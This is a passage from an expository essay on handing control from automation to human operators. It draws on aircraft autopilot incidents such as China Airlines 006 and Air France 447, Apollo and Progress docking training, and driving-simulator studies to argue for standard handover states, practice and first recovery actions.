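The alert lets the pilots take over when they are ready instead of being surprised, but its threshold is difficult to choose. An autopilot often holds small forces for ordinary reasons, such as uneven fuel in the wings. If the threshold is low enough for the alert to sound every time, pilots may learn to ignore it. If the threshold is too high, they may have only a few seconds before the autopilot disconnects.

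Pilots can also create an out-of-trim condition by pushing on the controls while the autopilot is still connected. The automatic trim system may respond to the push as it would to a disturbance, slowly trimming the aircraft against it. When the autopilot then disconnects, the trim remains and the aircraft pitches suddenly. The FAA circular says that trim should not build up this way. It also recommends that an autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushes hard enough to show a clear intention to override it, about 25 pounds of force on some aircraft.

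Pilots may still misunderstand what they control. The circular reports that pilots who switched aircraft types have confused the button for abandoning a landing with the one that disconnects the automatic throttle. It also warns that a mode display may not be enough when pilots are busy, so designers should add an alert if missing a mode change would be dangerous.

### When the machine responds differently

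Even when the command doesn't jump at handover, the person taking over may give the wrong commands because the machine no longer responds as they expect. On the Space Shuttle's third flight, the automatic landing system flew the craft down to about 125 feet. When the crew switched to manual control, the Shuttle began to oscillate severely, according to Ragsdale. This was a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections come slightly too late and make the next error larger. On later flights, pilots took over much higher, near the start of the final turn towards the runway, which gave them far more time to get used to the controls.

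Drivers have a similar problem when a car changes speed while driving itself. The same turn of the steering wheel moves a car sideways much more sharply at 110 km/h than at 40 km/h. Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, tested how people cope with such a change in a real car on a track. They changed the steering ratio, which is how far the steering wheel turns for each degree the road wheels turn.

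According to a Stanford University report on the study (Kubota, 2016), 22 drivers drove a 15-second course with a straight and a lane change, and the car drove itself back to the start after each run. They drove the course four times with normal steering, ten times with altered steering and then six times with normal steering again. The alteration changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so a driver who had needed to turn the steering wheel 30 degrees now needed to turn it only 4. The researchers told the drivers about each change in advance and let them try the steering on the straight.

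Drivers still steered very differently after the ratio changed. They turned the wheel too far or not far enough and wobbled it to correct the error, though no one missed the lane change. When normal steering returned, they had to adjust again, and at first turned the wheel too little. They knew about the change but had to learn the new movement by making it. *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving* (Mole, Markkula and colleagues, 2019) puts the time needed at one to two minutes, or four to eight runs of the course. This is much longer than the 10 seconds' notice a car must give under UN Regulation No. 157.

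The size of the effect may be different in ordinary driving. The new ratio made the steering 7.5 times as sensitive. If a car's sideways response grows with the square of its speed, this matches a change from about 40 to 110 km/h. Most speed changes during automated driving are smaller, although a driver might hand over control in a town and take it back on a motorway. The course also required the same manoeuvre every time, so it did not test how quickly people would adjust to varied traffic.

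Drivers did not need a period of adjustment, however, when the researchers changed the force needed to turn the wheel. *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties* (Russell, 2015), a thesis based on experiments with the same kind of lane change, concludes that people steer by the wheel's angle, not its resistance. If designers cannot keep both the same across a handover, they should preserve the relationship between the wheel's angle and the car's motion rather than the steering force.

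Drivers might be able to adjust by watching the road while the car speeds up. Mole and colleagues tested this with 20 people in a simulator. The car steered itself round a bend for 10 to 12 seconds, then the driver steered for 10. The researchers made the ground appear to move 50% faster or slower than the car's real speed. This changed the car's position in the lane by about 10 centimetres when they did it while people were steering, but had no clear effect on the steering afterwards when they did it only during the automated part.

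Mole and colleagues infer that people adjust to a new speed mainly by steering rather than by watching. The evidence is indirect, because drivers might have adjusted while watching and then readjusted almost instantly when they took over. The researchers consider this unlikely, since steering errors in earlier experiments took several seconds to develop. The automated period lasted only 12 seconds, however, so the experiment cannot show what people would learn from half an hour of watching.

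Designers can choose a handover speed close to the one at which the driver last steered, or hand over on a straight road, where the first steering movements can be small. A car with electronic steering could also change its steering ratio with speed, so that the same turn of the wheel always has a similar effect. The car could also let the driver steer briefly while the automation can still take over again, much as Armstrong tried the manual controls for ten seconds.

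### Passing control gradually

Another approach is to let the driver and the automation steer together for a few seconds. Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, model both as applying a turning force to the same steering wheel. Each tries to keep the car on a planned path, and a number α sets how much weight each gives to errors:

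driver's weight = α × driver's maximum

automation's weight = (1 − α) × automation's maximum

The value of α ranges from 0, when the automation has full control, to 1, when the driver does. A sudden handover changes α from 0 to 1 in a single step, while a gradual one might raise it steadily over several seconds. Shehmar and colleagues propose an adaptive version in which the automation helps more when the car drifts from the planned path or points in the wrong direction. In lane-change tests with human drivers, the adaptive version reduced deviations from the path and the drivers' effort compared with conventional transitions.

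The adaptive method helps a driver who is struggling to follow the planned path, but it is less suitable if the driver has taken over because that path is wrong. If the driver steers around a fallen load, the controller measures the deliberate change of path as an error and steers back towards the load. It would also have measured Armstrong's flight beyond the computer's landing site as an error. The driver therefore needs a way to take full control at once, such as a firm turn of the wheel.

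Gradual transfer can also leave a driver unsure how much of the steering force comes from the automation. If that help ends in a curve, the driver may turn the wheel too little. P66 avoided this uncertainty by assigning each function entirely to either the commander or the computer. Steering is harder to divide this way, because the driver and the automation have to act on the same wheel.

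## Training people from the planned state

Drivers in Russell and colleagues' study knew in advance that the steering had been altered, but they still needed several runs to steer well with it. People who may have to take over from an automatic system should practice before they have to do it for real. Instructors can plan that practice much more easily if they know what state the machine will be in at handover.

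With a standard handover state, every practice run can start from the state in which the person will actually take over. The lunar module's powered descent took about 12 minutes, but the commander flew only about the last 2 by hand. Ignoring reset time, an hour in a simulator allows about 5 complete descents or 30 repeats of the manual part.

Instructors can also compare runs that start the same way. Suppose a pilot's sideways speed at touchdown has a standard deviation of 0.5 feet per second when the start is always the same, and varying the start adds variation with a standard deviation of 1 foot per second. The combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.1 feet per second, and the instructors need five times as many runs to detect the same improvement. A known start also lets them drill one part of the task alone. For example, they can set the height and descent rate correctly so that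 the pilot only has to remove a sideways drift.

NASA kept the longer Apollo rendezvous until Apollo 14 mainly because its final approach was always the same, which made it easier to teach. NASA had first preferred it because its burns were smaller, so one bad burn in an unproven spacecraft would do less harm, but that reason became weaker as confidence in the guidance grew.

Standard procedures also let one crew build on another's experience. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, writes in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that crews could not change a procedure that had worked on an earlier flight just because they preferred another. The Apollo 11 crew could therefore concentrate on the few tasks that nobody had yet done, such as the landing.

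### The lunar landing trainer

When a pilot tilts a hovering craft to move it sideways, its sideways acceleration is

a = g tan θ

where g is the strength of gravity and θ is the angle of tilt. At 10 degrees this gives 1.7 m/s² on Earth but only 0.29 m/s² on the Moon. A pilot drifting at 3 m/s can stop in less than 2 seconds on Earth, but the same tilt takes more than 10 seconds on the Moon. Someone with a helicopter pilot's habits would start to brake much too late.

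NASA therefore built a training craft that flew on Earth as the lunar module would on the Moon. A jet engine pointed straight down and carried five-sixths of the weight, as NASA's *Astronaut Armstrong Survives LLRV Crash* explains. Hydrogen peroxide rockets carried the rest and simulated the module's descent engine. The jet hung in a pivoting mount and could stay vertical when the pilot tilted the frame, so only the rockets' smaller thrust pushed the craft sideways.

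The later version had the lunar module's hand controller and a similar attitude hold. Its instruments were larger than the real ones because the pilot sat in an ejection seat instead of standing, and so was further away from them. Designers gave up on copying the module's window exactly because the pilot would have seen too little to fly safely.

NASA (2023), in a history of the trainer, sets out the first 11 flights:

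| Flight | What the pilot practised |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Getting used to the craft, with the jet locked to the frame |
| 4 | Landing on the lift rockets, with the jet held vertical |
| 5 | Entering simulated lunar gravity, then landing normally |
| 6–7 | Moving forwards, then sideways, in lunar gravity |
| 8 | Entering and leaving lunar gravity |
| 9–10 | Entering lunar gravity from a hover |
| 11 | Entering lunar gravity while already moving |

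Pilots learned each movement separately, then started from a hover, and only at the end started with some speed, as they would above the Moon. Trainers could plan this order because they knew that final state in advance.

By early 1970 NASA planned at least 22 flights for each commander and backup commander, who first had to learn to fly helicopters. After the 11 flights in the table, they flew 11 complete simulated landings, which covered roughly the last 500 feet. They had to qualify three months before the mission and kept practising until two to four weeks before launch. The second astronaut in the module trained only on a tethered craft, because NASA thought it very unlikely that he would have to replace the commander so close to the ground.

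Three of the training craft crashed, and all three pilots ejected safely. The first crash, in May 1968, was a failed takeover. When the rockets ran low on propellant, the pilot was supposed to switch back to flying on the jet alone, and the handbook implied that he had about six seconds to do so once the warning light became steady. Neil Armstrong did not have those six seconds, because a sensor in one tank had failed to give a proper warning. His light became steady about one second after the gas that pressurised the propellant had begun to escape. The attitude thrusters lost their supply, and Armstrong ejected about 200 feet up.

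The second crash happened in December 1968, when a sudden change in wind speed or direction exceeded what the controls could correct. The Moon has no wind, so this risk existed only in training. According to NASA's *50 Years Ago*, the main electrical system failed on a third craft in January 1971, and the backup did not take over.

The shortage of working craft also left some astronauts less prepared than others. In late February 1970, about six weeks before Apollo 13's launch, its commander, Jim Lovell, still had 14 training flights to make, and his backup, John Young, had not started his 22. If a late change had put Young in command with little training, the module would have delivered him to the same arrival range as Lovell, but his manageable range would probably have been narrower.

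NASA asked the first two commanders to land on the Moon whether the training was worth the danger. Armstrong compared it to an expensive insurance policy and wanted the training to continue. Charles Conrad wanted pilots to fly the trainer as close to launch as practical. All six landings succeeded, but every commander had trained this way, so there is no untrained commander to compare them with. More specific evidence comes from Armstrong, who found the real approach very much like the practice ones, and from Young, who later commanded Apollo 16 and said much the same.

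The flying trainer did not fully match the Moon landing. Armstrong's main problem on the Moon was finding a clear spot among rocks, and he told NASA that the other simulators could not reproduce it. Even in the flying trainer, pilots had to imitate it by choosing a landing place and then changing their minds on the way down. Armstrong also drifted left unintentionally near touchdown and could not explain why.

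### The docking of Progress MS-33

The Progress MS-33 docking in March 2026 had a much easier starting state. According to Live Science's *Russian rocket en route to ISS suffers major antenna glitch*, NASA revealed about 40 minutes after the 22 March launch that one of the cargo ship's two antennas for Kurs, its automatic rendezvous system, had not deployed properly. Controllers near Moscow kept trying to free it while the ship followed its normal two-day route.

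The backup is TORU, a remote control system in the station's Zvezda module. A cosmonaut watches video and data from the ship and steers it with hand controllers. According to Lenta.ru's *«Прогресс МС-33» пристыкуют к МКС в ручном режиме* (2026), Sergey Kud-Sverchkov said the day before docking that the crew already assumed the ship could not dock automatically. They planned to take control when the ground told them to, without waiting for a failure message.

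Zak (2026), in *Progress MS-33*, gives these times for 24 March:

| Moscow time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:33 to 16:08 | Six automatic burns, the first at 495 km from the station and the last at 600 m |
| About 16:05 | Kud-Sverchkov tests TORU |
| About 16:25 | Ship finishes flying round the station and holds its position; crew switches to TORU |
| About 16:29 | Ground clears the final approach |
| 16:40:47 | Contact |
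| 16:46:00 | Docking complete |

Kud-Sverchkov tested the controls when the ship was about a kilometre away, 20 minutes before he needed them. If they had not worked, there would still have been time to change the plan.

NASA had announced a takeover at 200 metres, but Kud-Sverchkov put the actual distance at 180 metres, according to Nezavisimaya Gazeta's *Командир МКС рассказал, как прошла ручная стыковка корабля «Прогресс» со станцией* (2026). The ship was holding its position, so its speed relative to the station was close to zero. It then covered the 180 metres in just under 12 minutes, an average of about 0.25 m/s. Controllers had planned another pause at 30 metres but cancelled it and ordered a short stop at 3 metres instead.

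The ship docked with the Poisk module. Kud-Sverchkov said that the ship responded precisely and that almost everything felt as it had in the simulator on the ground. He was at most slightly nervous, and only at the start.

This is a good example of a standard handover state. The automation stopped the ship close to the planned distance, and the pilot had trained to dock from there. But this is a single success in which the pilot had long notice and the ship was stationary at handover, so it provides little evidence of how far from that state a cosmonaut could still have docked the ship.

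### How cosmonauts and astronauts practise

On 13 August 2026 Sergey Teteryatnikov and his backup, Arutyun Kiviryan, took an exam in the same task at Russia's cosmonaut training centre. Each performed four dockings at different ports, some in light and some in shadow, according to Rambler's *Космонавты миссии Crew-13 отработали ручную стыковку "Прогресса" с МКС* (2026). Instructors introduced faults, which the candidates had to recognise, report aloud and deal with while flying. Both received the top grade, according to Zakon.kz's *Разгерметизация и ручная стыковка*. Other cosmonauts practised testing the TORU link with a docked cargo ship and responding to an air leak in Poisk.

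The examination varies the port, the light and the faults, but the task always begins with a Progress ship near the station, so a few sessions can cover much of the arrival range. A crew that might have to take over at any point in a two-day flight would need far more sessions.

Cosmonauts continue to practise in orbit. A photograph from NASA (2021) shows Kud-Sverchkov practising with TORU during an earlier stay, five years before he needed it. NASA's *Mikhail Tyurin Practices Manual Docking Techniques* (2013) shows Tyurin preparing for a ship due a week later. When the ship's automatic system failed close to the station, his crewmate Oleg Kotov docked it by hand.

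Cosmonauts also sit at the controls during automatic arrivals, as two did in September 2025. They watch a normal approach from the position where they would take over, though they don't steer. Each routine docking therefore refreshes part of the skill with almost no extra effort.

NASA similarly fixed the starting states of the manual piloting test on Artemis II, its first crewed mission to the Moon since Apollo. Under the plan, the Orion spacecraft would separate from the rocket's upper stage and turn automatically to face it from about 300 feet (90 metres) away. After clearance from the ground, a pilot would fly to within about 30 feet of the stage and make small movements to judge how well Orion handled. Orion would then back away while the stage turned, and the crew would make a second approach.

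Orion never had to touch the stage, so the crew could concentrate on how the spacecraft flew. Pilots could also rehearse each approach in a simulator from its planned start, so engineers could fairly compare the simulated craft with the real one. The test is weaker evidence about taking over after a failure, because it was planned and everything was working.

### Handovers that drivers can expect

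Most drivers will never have training like this, but the automation can still make its handovers familiar. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) used a driving simulator to compare automation that switched off at regular intervals with automation that switched off when an eye tracker showed that the driver had been looking away from the road for too long.

When the handovers were regular, drivers looked at the centre of the road more, and more steadily. About 10 seconds after the handover, their steering also became more stable than in the other condition. But drivers in both conditions took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane. This experiment is the usual source for the figure of about 40 seconds.

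It's hard to tell how much of the benefit came from predictability. In the second condition, drivers had by definition just been looking away from the road, so they might have steered worse even if they had known when the handover was coming. Comparing regular handovers with ones at random times would separate the two effects. The experiment made only the timing predictable, so it did not test whether a standard speed, lane or gap would help.

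Merat and colleagues acknowledge that switching the automation off at regular intervals is not a practical way to keep drivers involved. A motorway exit is a more natural place for regular takeovers. A driver who takes over at the same exit every working day practises the same handover more than 200 times a year, as long as the car arrives in much the same state each time.

### How fast skills fade

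Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined the results of 53 articles about people who had stopped practising a skill. They lost almost no skill within a day, but after more than a year their performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then scored below 92% of the group's original scores. Performance fell less on physical tasks than on mental ones.

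Skill at continuous steering seems to last especially well. In *Factors in the Retention and Relearning of Perceptual-Motor Skill*, Fleishman and Parker (1962) trained people on a tracking task that resembled flying a radar interception. After two years without practice, the trainees had lost little of their skill, and they recovered most of the loss within minutes of resuming.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found a similar difference among airline pilots. They tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

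These results qualify Bainbridge's argument about fading manual skill, because an experienced person's judgement of the situation may fade before their manual skill does. The pilots had flown by hand for years before they relied on automation, and the people in the tracking experiment had trained for weeks. A driver who learned to take over in one afternoon has had much less practice.

Time away from training is at best a rough guide to how well someone will perform. The commander steering a Progress ship when it hit the Mir station in 1997 had last trained for docking months earlier, but Kud-Sverchkov had been in orbit for almost four months when he docked one successfully.

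### Setting the programme

Practice should begin at the nominal handover state and then spread over the whole arrival range. Randomly chosen starts cover that range poorly because most of them fall near the middle. If one quantity, such as speed, follows a bell curve, fewer than 5% of starts lie more than two standard deviations from the planned value. A trainee who makes 22 random runs has a 36% chance of never meeting such a start. Instructors should therefore choose extreme starts much more often than they occur.

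Trainees can't practise every combination of starting conditions. Low, planned and high values of three quantities make 27 combinations, and five quantities make 243. Dispersion analysis can show which combinations are likely. If a low craft is usually also too far forward, for example, a practice run should include both errors. Some runs should also start just outside the manageable range, so that trainees learn to recognise when to back away or stop.

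Refreshers should come before the weaker trainees fall below the required standard. Suppose scores after training average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.04, everyone loses 0.01 a month, and the pass mark is 0.75. The average trainee reaches the pass mark after ten months, but a tenth of the group will be below it after five. To find the real rate of loss, instructors have to test people after different gaps without letting them warm up first, since a few minutes' practice can hide the loss. The refresher should include diagnosing faults as well as steering.

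A short examination can't establish high reliability if it only counts successes. The table gives the chance that someone completes every run:

| True success rate per run | Passes 4 runs out of 4 | Passes 22 runs out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 66% | 10% |
| 95% | 81% | 32% |
| 99% | 96% | 80% |

Someone who fails one docking in five has a 41% chance of completing four in a row. A longer examination would fail most such people, but it would also fail one in five of those who succeed 99% of the time.

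Measuring how close each run came to a limit reveals more than counting successful runs. If the touchdown speeds in Hackler and colleagues' simulated lunar landings follow a bell curve, with 95% of them between 4.9 and 6.9 feet per second, about 1.5% exceed the landing gear's limit of 7. A pilot with the same spread has about a 70% chance of making 22 landings without exceeding 7, so a count would probably miss the problem. The estimate depends on the speeds following the curve near its edge, but the instructor can at least see from it that the margin is thin. A pass mark can then require a minimum margin as well as a successful ending.

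Training also has to keep up with changes to the automation. Low assumed that any change to a spacecraft voids all earlier test and flight experience. The Apollo change control board considered 1,697 changes in about two years and approved 1,341. Simulators had to include even the last-minute ones.

Operators of most machines don't need to repeat the whole course after every change. Designers can first recalculate the arrival range. If an update makes a car follow the lorry ahead at 45 metres instead of 60, drivers who have practised with gaps of 35 to 80 metres may only need to be told. If the new gap is 25 metres, they need to practise at that distance. Operators also need new practice if the machine responds differently to its controls, even if the handover state stays the same.

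Space agencies can retrain a crew in the simulator after such a change, but carmakers send software updates to thousands of owners who have never been trained to take over. Carmakers therefore have a stronger reason to keep the handover state and the controls the same from one version to the next.

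## Takeovers that begin somewhere else

Practising from a planned state only helps if the machine reaches that state before the person takes over. The main objection to this approach is that a failure serious enough to force a takeover may also keep the machine from reaching the planned state, leaving people with a harder takeover than the one they practised. For example, a car whose cameras fail halfway through a lane change cannot first settle into its lane at a steady speed.

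### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet over the Pacific, about ten hours out of Taipei. The outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three, and about 90 seconds later it stopped producing thrust. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder. It kept the wings level by turning the control wheel left, and could turn it no further than 22.9 degrees.

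The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, reconstructed the next minutes from the flight recorder. These figures come from the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986):

| Time before the captain disconnected the autopilot | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 min 20 s | 7° left | 2° left |
| 1 min 45 s | 20° left | 3° left |
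| 1 min 7 s | 22.9° left (the limit) | 3° left |
| 52 s | 22.9° left | Level |
| 17 s | 22° left | 23° right |
| 0 s | 20° left | 64° right |

The bank hardly changed while the wheel moved to its limit, much as the level holds steady in Bainbridge's leaking tank. The wheel's position was the clearest sign of trouble in the cockpit, but pilots did not normally check it when they scanned their instruments. The captain was watching the airspeed, which had fallen from 251 to 221 knots, and had not noticed how far the aircraft had rolled when he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster.

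By then the aircraft was in a very poor handover state. A banked aircraft needs extra lift to hold its height, so its stall speed rises from V to

V / √(cos φ)

where φ is the angle of bank. The aircraft stalled at about 155 knots with its wings level, which makes about 234 knots at 64 degrees. At 221 knots it could not have held its height in that bank.

The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. It entered cloud, and the pilots thought their attitude displays had failed, although the NTSB found no evidence that they had. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. Parts of the tail had broken off, and two people had serious injuries.

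The captain had dealt with an engine failure or shutdown on 11 simulator flights during his initial training. But the airline's simulator course did not include recovery from extreme attitudes, so the crew had not practised for the state in which they took over. The NTSB found that the courses at major US airlines were similar.

The engine failure was manageable. The same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the previous four days, and both crews restarted it at lower altitude and carried on. Boeing's training manual also gave a procedure for an engine failure on autopilot, in which the pilot adds thrust, trims the rudder until the control wheel is roughly centred, and only then disconnects the autopilot, with a firm hold on the controls. The captain did not use the rudder before he lost control. The NTSB considered fatigue, since it was after 2 a.m. in Taipei, but blamed distraction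 and over-reliance on the autopilot.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigator BEA, describes what happened next.

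When the copilots took over, the aircraft was cruising normally at 35,000 feet and about 275 knots, with its nose about 2.5 degrees above the horizon. It began to roll to the right, the speed on the left-hand display dropped to 60 knots, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against stalling. But the aircraft was still flying at a safe speed, and the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. If the copilots had kept the wings level and left the pitch and thrust roughly unchanged, the aircraft would probably have stayed close to its cruising state.

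Instead, the copilot who was flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet. A climb uses up speed unless the engines supply the extra energy. If thrust only balances drag, then

v₂² = v₁² − 2gh

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds before and after a climb of height h. At about 237 m/s, a climb of 3,000 feet (914 metres) leaves 196 m/s, a loss of 17%. The actual loss was larger.

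The stall warning began sounding continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The copilot selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. When the captain returned about 50 seconds later, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. The stall warning then stopped because the measured speeds had become too unreliable for the system to use. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again, so a correct action seemed to make things worse. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

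Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, one four months earlier and the other six. But that practice covered a different part of the flight, and they lacked training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speeds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

This gap also undermined the safety analysis. Airbus had classified a sudden drop in the indicated speeds as a "major" failure, below "critical" and "catastrophic", on the assumption that crews had been trained in the procedure for it. BEA lists 16 incidents in cruise between February 2005 and March 2009 in which water or ice may have blocked at least two probes. The stall warning sounded briefly in six of them. Those crews kept control, which suggests that the failure was usually manageable, but the industry had several years' notice that it was happening in cruise.

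### The Progress collision with Mir

On 25 June 1997, the cosmonaut Vasily Tsibliev steered a Progress cargo ship towards the Mir space station by remote control, although nothing had failed. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* explains that Russia could no longer afford Kurs, the Ukrainian automatic docking system, so it was switching to remote control with TORU.

According to NASA, Tsibliev had trouble making out Mir on the video screen because it looked much like the clouds below it. The ship was approaching fast, and it hit a solar array and a radiator on Spektr, one of the station's modules. Spektr began to leak air. NASA (1997) reported that day that the crew had closed the hatch to the module. The station lost about half its power.

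Unlike Kud-Sverchkov, who took over a stationary ship 180 metres from the station in 2026, Tsibliev had to control a moving ship from much further away, with a poor view. A pilot can estimate distance from the station's size on the screen, but a 10% error in judging that size puts the estimate off by about 18 metres at 180 metres and 200 metres at 2 kilometres. A wrong closing speed also takes longer to notice when the picture is unclear.

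Tsibliev had a good reputation as an operator of the remote control system. His last simulator practice had been four months earlier, before launch, because Mir had no simulator on board.

Energia, the company responsible for Mir, put crew errors first among the causes. But Ryumin (1997), in *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR*, acknowledged that earlier favourable results had apparently been insufficient and that extra restrictions could have guaranteed safety. A run of successes is weak evidence that the manageable range is wide.

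Energia was also judging an operation for which it was responsible. The Daily Universe noted at the time that sceptics could question a Russian commission's verdict against the crew, because Russia had an interest in showing that technical problems on Mir were not to blame. Even if Tsibliev made serious mistakes, the planners had given him a starting state in which mistakes were hard to see. The accident therefore supports choosing that state carefully, but provides little evidence about failures that prevent a machine from reaching it.

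### The same failure in an unfamiliar form

Both airline crews had experienced their type of failure in a simulator but responded badly to it in flight. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested how common this is. They presented 18 airline pilots with three events that pilots regularly practise: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the events both in the form used in training and in a less predictable form.

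In the familiar form, the pilots responded correctly and in much the same way. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) reports that they were slower and made more mistakes in the unfamiliar form. Their responses also varied much more from pilot to pilot. They knew what to do about a stall, for example, but had little practice in recognising one. Someone who always practises takeovers from the same state after the same announcement may have this problem too.

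Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch institute TNO tested a remedy with 20 airline pilots. The pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, which most of them did not know well. Each pilot took about half an hour to make 14 practice runs with an engine or rudder failure.

Ten of the pilots practised one type of failure at a time and knew in advance what would fail and how to respond. The other ten practised the failures in mixed order, with varied timing, wind and side of engine failure. Before each new pair of runs, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong.

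In the main test, the right engine gradually lost power after take-off began, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. At low speed, the remaining controls could not counter strong uneven thrust, so the pilots had to land faster than usual or with little power, which none of them had practised.

| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
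| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle setting of the good engine as speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |

The difference in landings is probably too large to be due to chance, even with so few pilots. But the pilots took the test shortly after practising, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts. The benefit may also be limited to related problems. In another test, the airspeed indicator slowly drifted from the true speed, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to identify the fault.

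The varied group generally took longer to identify failures during practice, so an instructor who compared the groups at that stage might have chosen the less effective method.

The experiment is not evidence against standard starting states, because every practice run in both groups began either on the runway or in an approach about 90 seconds from it. The researchers varied what happened next and how much the pilots knew about it. Instructors can likewise start most runs from a standard handover state but not always announce what has failed.

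### Warning earlier and masking less

The simplest reply to the objection is to hand over before the state gets worse. On China Airlines 006, an alert when the control wheel reached 15 degrees would have sounded while the aircraft was almost level and flying at about 245 knots, nearly two minutes before the captain disconnected the autopilot. It would have directed his attention to the right problem with time to trim the rudder. US guidance on autopilots now recommends such an alert.

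Early warning works well when a failure develops slowly and the automation can measure how much it is compensating. It would have helped much less on Air France 447, where the speed readings failed within seconds. However, the copilots expected rougher air, and one of them warned the cabin crew about four minutes before the autopilot disconnected. They could have used that time to agree what pitch and thrust to hold if the automation failed. Designers can have the system prompt a crew to prepare when conditions make a takeover more likely.

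Another approach is to limit how much the automation can mask, so that the handover happens while the machine is closer to its normal state. This requires an alert when the automation reaches the limit. On China Airlines 006, the autopilot reached its wheel limit of 22.9 degrees and stayed connected while the aircraft rolled. It would have reached a 10-degree limit about two minutes before the captain disconnected it, but without an alert, the lower limit would only have made the roll start about a minute earlier.

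Limits can also cause unnecessary takeovers. While the engine was still running at low power, the autopilot needed 6 to 10 degrees of wheel to keep the aircraft steady. A 5-degree limit would have disengaged the autopilot during a problem it could handle. It is usually better to let the automation compensate and show how much of its range it has used, with the limit as a backup in case people miss the display.

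### First actions that restore a standard state

When a takeover does begin outside the manageable range, people can learn one action that brings the machine back. Suppose R is the set of states from which this action reliably leads into the manageable range M. The designers then need the arrival range A to lie inside the two sets together:

A ⊆ M ∪ R

The backup controllers in the ping-pong experiment widened the robot's range in the same way. The action does not have to complete the task, so R can be much wider than M. But it uses time, propellant or height, and the person must have enough left to finish the task.

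The action should also be simple enough to perform before the person understands what has happened. A sudden shock can disrupt complex movements for up to 10 seconds and impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds, according to Diarra and colleagues. On Air France 447, the continuous stall warning started within a minute of the shock. A procedure that began with a diagnosis would have used up most of the time in which the crew could easily have recovered.

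**A known pitch and thrust.** An aircraft at a given weight and altitude settles at a predictable speed if the pilot holds a particular pitch and thrust. The pilot can do this without speed readings, so it suits the failure on Air France 447 well. Airbus already required crews to memorise steps for unreliable airspeed, but the copilots did not connect the failure with them. A first action is of little use if people need to identify the exact failure before they remember what to do. Crews could instead learn to check pitch and thrust after every unexpected autopilot disconnection.

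The same action fails once the aircraft is in a deep stall. In its last recorded moments, Air France 447 was descending and moving forwards at about 55 m/s each, so its path pointed 45 degrees below the horizon. Its nose was 16 degrees above the horizon. Ignoring the wind, the air therefore met the aircraft at an angle of about 61 degrees. Lowering the nose to the cruising pitch of 2.5 degrees would still have left an angle of about 47 degrees at first, far too steep for the wings to work normally. The pilots needed to push the nose well below the horizon and keep it there. Crews therefore have to know when to switch from the first action for cruise to the first action for a stall.

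The crew of China Airlines 006 had a similar deadline. Trimming the rudder would have corrected the imbalance while the aircraft was still nearly level. At 64 degrees of bank, the captain first had to roll the wings level, which in cloud meant trusting the attitude display. Training may not help much at that moment. *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* concludes that current training helps pilots anticipate disorientation and respond once they have recognised it, but does little to help them recognise it as it happens.

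**A retreat.** A spacecraft pilot who cannot judge an approach can stop or back away to a known holding point and try again. Stopping requires a distance of

d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is the closing speed, t is the delay before the pilot brakes and a is the braking acceleration. Suppose a ship can brake at 0.1 m/s² and its pilot hesitates for 10 seconds. It needs 15 metres to stop from 1 m/s and 75 metres from 3 m/s. A retreat is therefore reliable only if the approach is slow enough and the pilot decides early enough.

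Planners can make that decision easier by setting a firm condition in advance. For example, a rule could require the pilot to stop the ship whenever the station is not clearly visible at 500 metres. Under that rule, Tsibliev would not have needed to know whether the clouds, the camera or the closing speed was the problem. It is probably the best protection against an approach like the one in 1997, though it will sometimes stop an approach that would have succeeded.

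A pilot on a bad landing approach can go around, which means adding power, climbing away and starting the approach again. This replaces an awkward state close to the ground with one that pilots practise often. Go-arounds also show how hard it is to get people to use a first action. A speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said that at least some of the conditions for a go-around are present in about 30% of fatal accidents each year. Investigators identified those conditions afterwards, so the crews may not have been aware of them. An automatic call when the aircraft is too fast or too high would help more than another reminder in training.

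### Training beyond the standard state

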